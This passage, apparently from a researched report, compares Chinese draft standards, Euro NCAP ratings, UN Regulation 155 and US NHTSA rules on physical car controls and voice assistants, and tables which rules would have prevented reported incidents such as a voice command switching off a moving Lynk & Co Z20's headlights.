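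Each control would need a fixed position that the driver can find by touch, and would have to confirm the action in a way the driver can feel or hear. The standard size is at least 10 by 10 millimetres, although other designs are possible if the driver can recognise their position by touch. The important controls would also have to keep working when the central screen freezes or goes dark. These requirements give the driver a way to correct a voice assistant, but don't limit what it may do.

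Published accounts conflict on whether the revision is already law. City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* describes it as a standard released by the ministry that applies from 1 July, but doesn't give the year. *China drafts new rules for cars* also treats physical controls as already mandatory. But Internet Info Agency still called the revision a draft on 17 August 2026. The Straits Times' *China carmakers go back to design basics with buttons and knobs* (2026), a Bloomberg report published after 20 October, refers to a proposal, and tv3.lt says that the final timetable depends on the standard's approval. The later and more specific accounts are more convincing, so the revision was still a draft in late October 2026.

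The start date has changed at least once in the reports:

| Source | Date for the revised standard |
|---|---|
| hi-tech.ua's *In China, physical buttons in cars will become a mandatory safety requirement*, an early report | 1 July 2026, for new models |
| SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026), on the draft of 12 February | 1 January 2027; physical-control clauses from the 13th month |
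| Internet Info Agency, 17 August | July 2027 |
| The Beijing News (2026), 25 August | July 2027 |
| The Straits Times, after 20 October | July 2027 |
| tv3.lt, on tests published in October | 1 July 2027 |

The first date has passed without a final standard. The best current estimate is July 2027, a proposed date that all the reports since August give, although some may have copied it from others. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, summarised the draft during the consultation, which ran until 13 April 2026. Under that draft, the clauses on physical controls would apply to new models a year later than the rest, and the standard would apply to already approved models from the 19th month. If the ministry moves the start to July 2027 and keeps these intervals, new models would need the switches only from July 2028, and already approved models would have to comply from January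 2029.

The Straits Times reports that Chery, BYD and Geely have already added buttons or dials to new models, mostly for functions such as air conditioning and volume. These controls cover the functions customers use most often, but they would not have helped the driver of the Z20.

### Europe, the United Nations and the United States

Euro NCAP, an organisation that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings, began to assess physical controls in 2026. It looks for direct physical controls for the turn signals, hazard lights, wipers, horn and emergency call system, but not the headlights. In results from October, according to tv3.lt, the Audi Q7 got full marks for its driving controls and the XPeng X9 got 20%. The published summaries don't mention voice commands, but a spoken command is unlikely to count as a physical control.

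Euro NCAP cannot ban carmakers from relying on touchscreens alone for these functions, although City News Service writes that the practice "will be banned". A carmaker can still sell a car with a poor score, and its only penalty is the rating.

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has more legal force. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers must show that they have a system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks for each type of vehicle and test their countermeasures. The regulation's annex of threats includes attacks on servers, software updates, USB ports and remote keys. It does not name voice commands, ultrasound or lasers, but the duty to assess risks is broad enough that an approval authority could ask a carmaker how its assistant responds to them. The regulation does not cover cases where the car misunderstands a genuine request, because these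 are not attacks.

In the United States, federal safety standard 101 sets requirements for vehicle controls, such as those for headlights, wipers and defrosters, and for their labels. It defines a control as the hand-operated part of a device, so voice commands are outside its scope. In 2013, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, published voluntary guidelines on distraction from tasks that need the driver's eyes and hands. It planned a later set for voice interfaces but does not appear to have published one.

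In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider false signals sent to sensors such as satellite navigation, cameras and radar, but it doesn't mention microphones. Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars and don't need government approval before selling them. If a voice assistant turned off the headlights of a moving car, NHTSA could treat this as a safety defect and order a recall, but probably only after drivers had reported it.

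### What each rule would have prevented

The table shows how the rules, whether draft or in force, apply to three reported failures and two possible ones that have not been confirmed in a car.

| Failure | Notice of 10 October | Lighting draft | GB 4094 draft | Euro NCAP, UN 155 and US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynk & Co Z20 turns off its headlights while moving | Voice clause: only if a passenger spoke. Switch clause: shorter darkness | Prevented | Shorter darkness | Not prevented |
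| Zeekr 007, stationary in Drive, turns off all its lights | Not prevented | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Sunroof on Hainan stays open in the rain | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Radio or a passenger turns off the wipers of a moving car | Prevented, if the car can identify the driver | Not prevented | Driver has a switch to restart them | Euro NCAP rewards a physical wiper control |
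| Ultrasound turns off the headlights of a moving car | Prevented, if the car can identify the driver | Prevented | Driver has a switch to restore them | UN 155 may lead the carmaker to test for it |

The term "prevented" applies only if the carmaker applies the rule to every path to the lamp or the wiper. Engineers can check this with the case matrix before the car is sold.

The physical controls would have mattered most in the second half of the Lynk & Co incident. In simulated tests that Internet Info Agency attributes to Euro NCAP, people needed 1.2 seconds to turn on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds on a touchscreen. The agency gives no details of the tests, so the figures are only a rough guide. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 97 metres in the extra 3.5 seconds.

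According to the available accounts, none of these rules sets a minimum success rate for the command that turns the lights back on. The lighting draft permits that command and requires the car to show where the switch is, but this helps only if the driver can find the switch in the dark. The notice would bar passengers from using the command. A regulator could close these gaps by requiring carmakers to test "lights on" in rain and road noise, and by letting passengers use commands that restore the driver's view.
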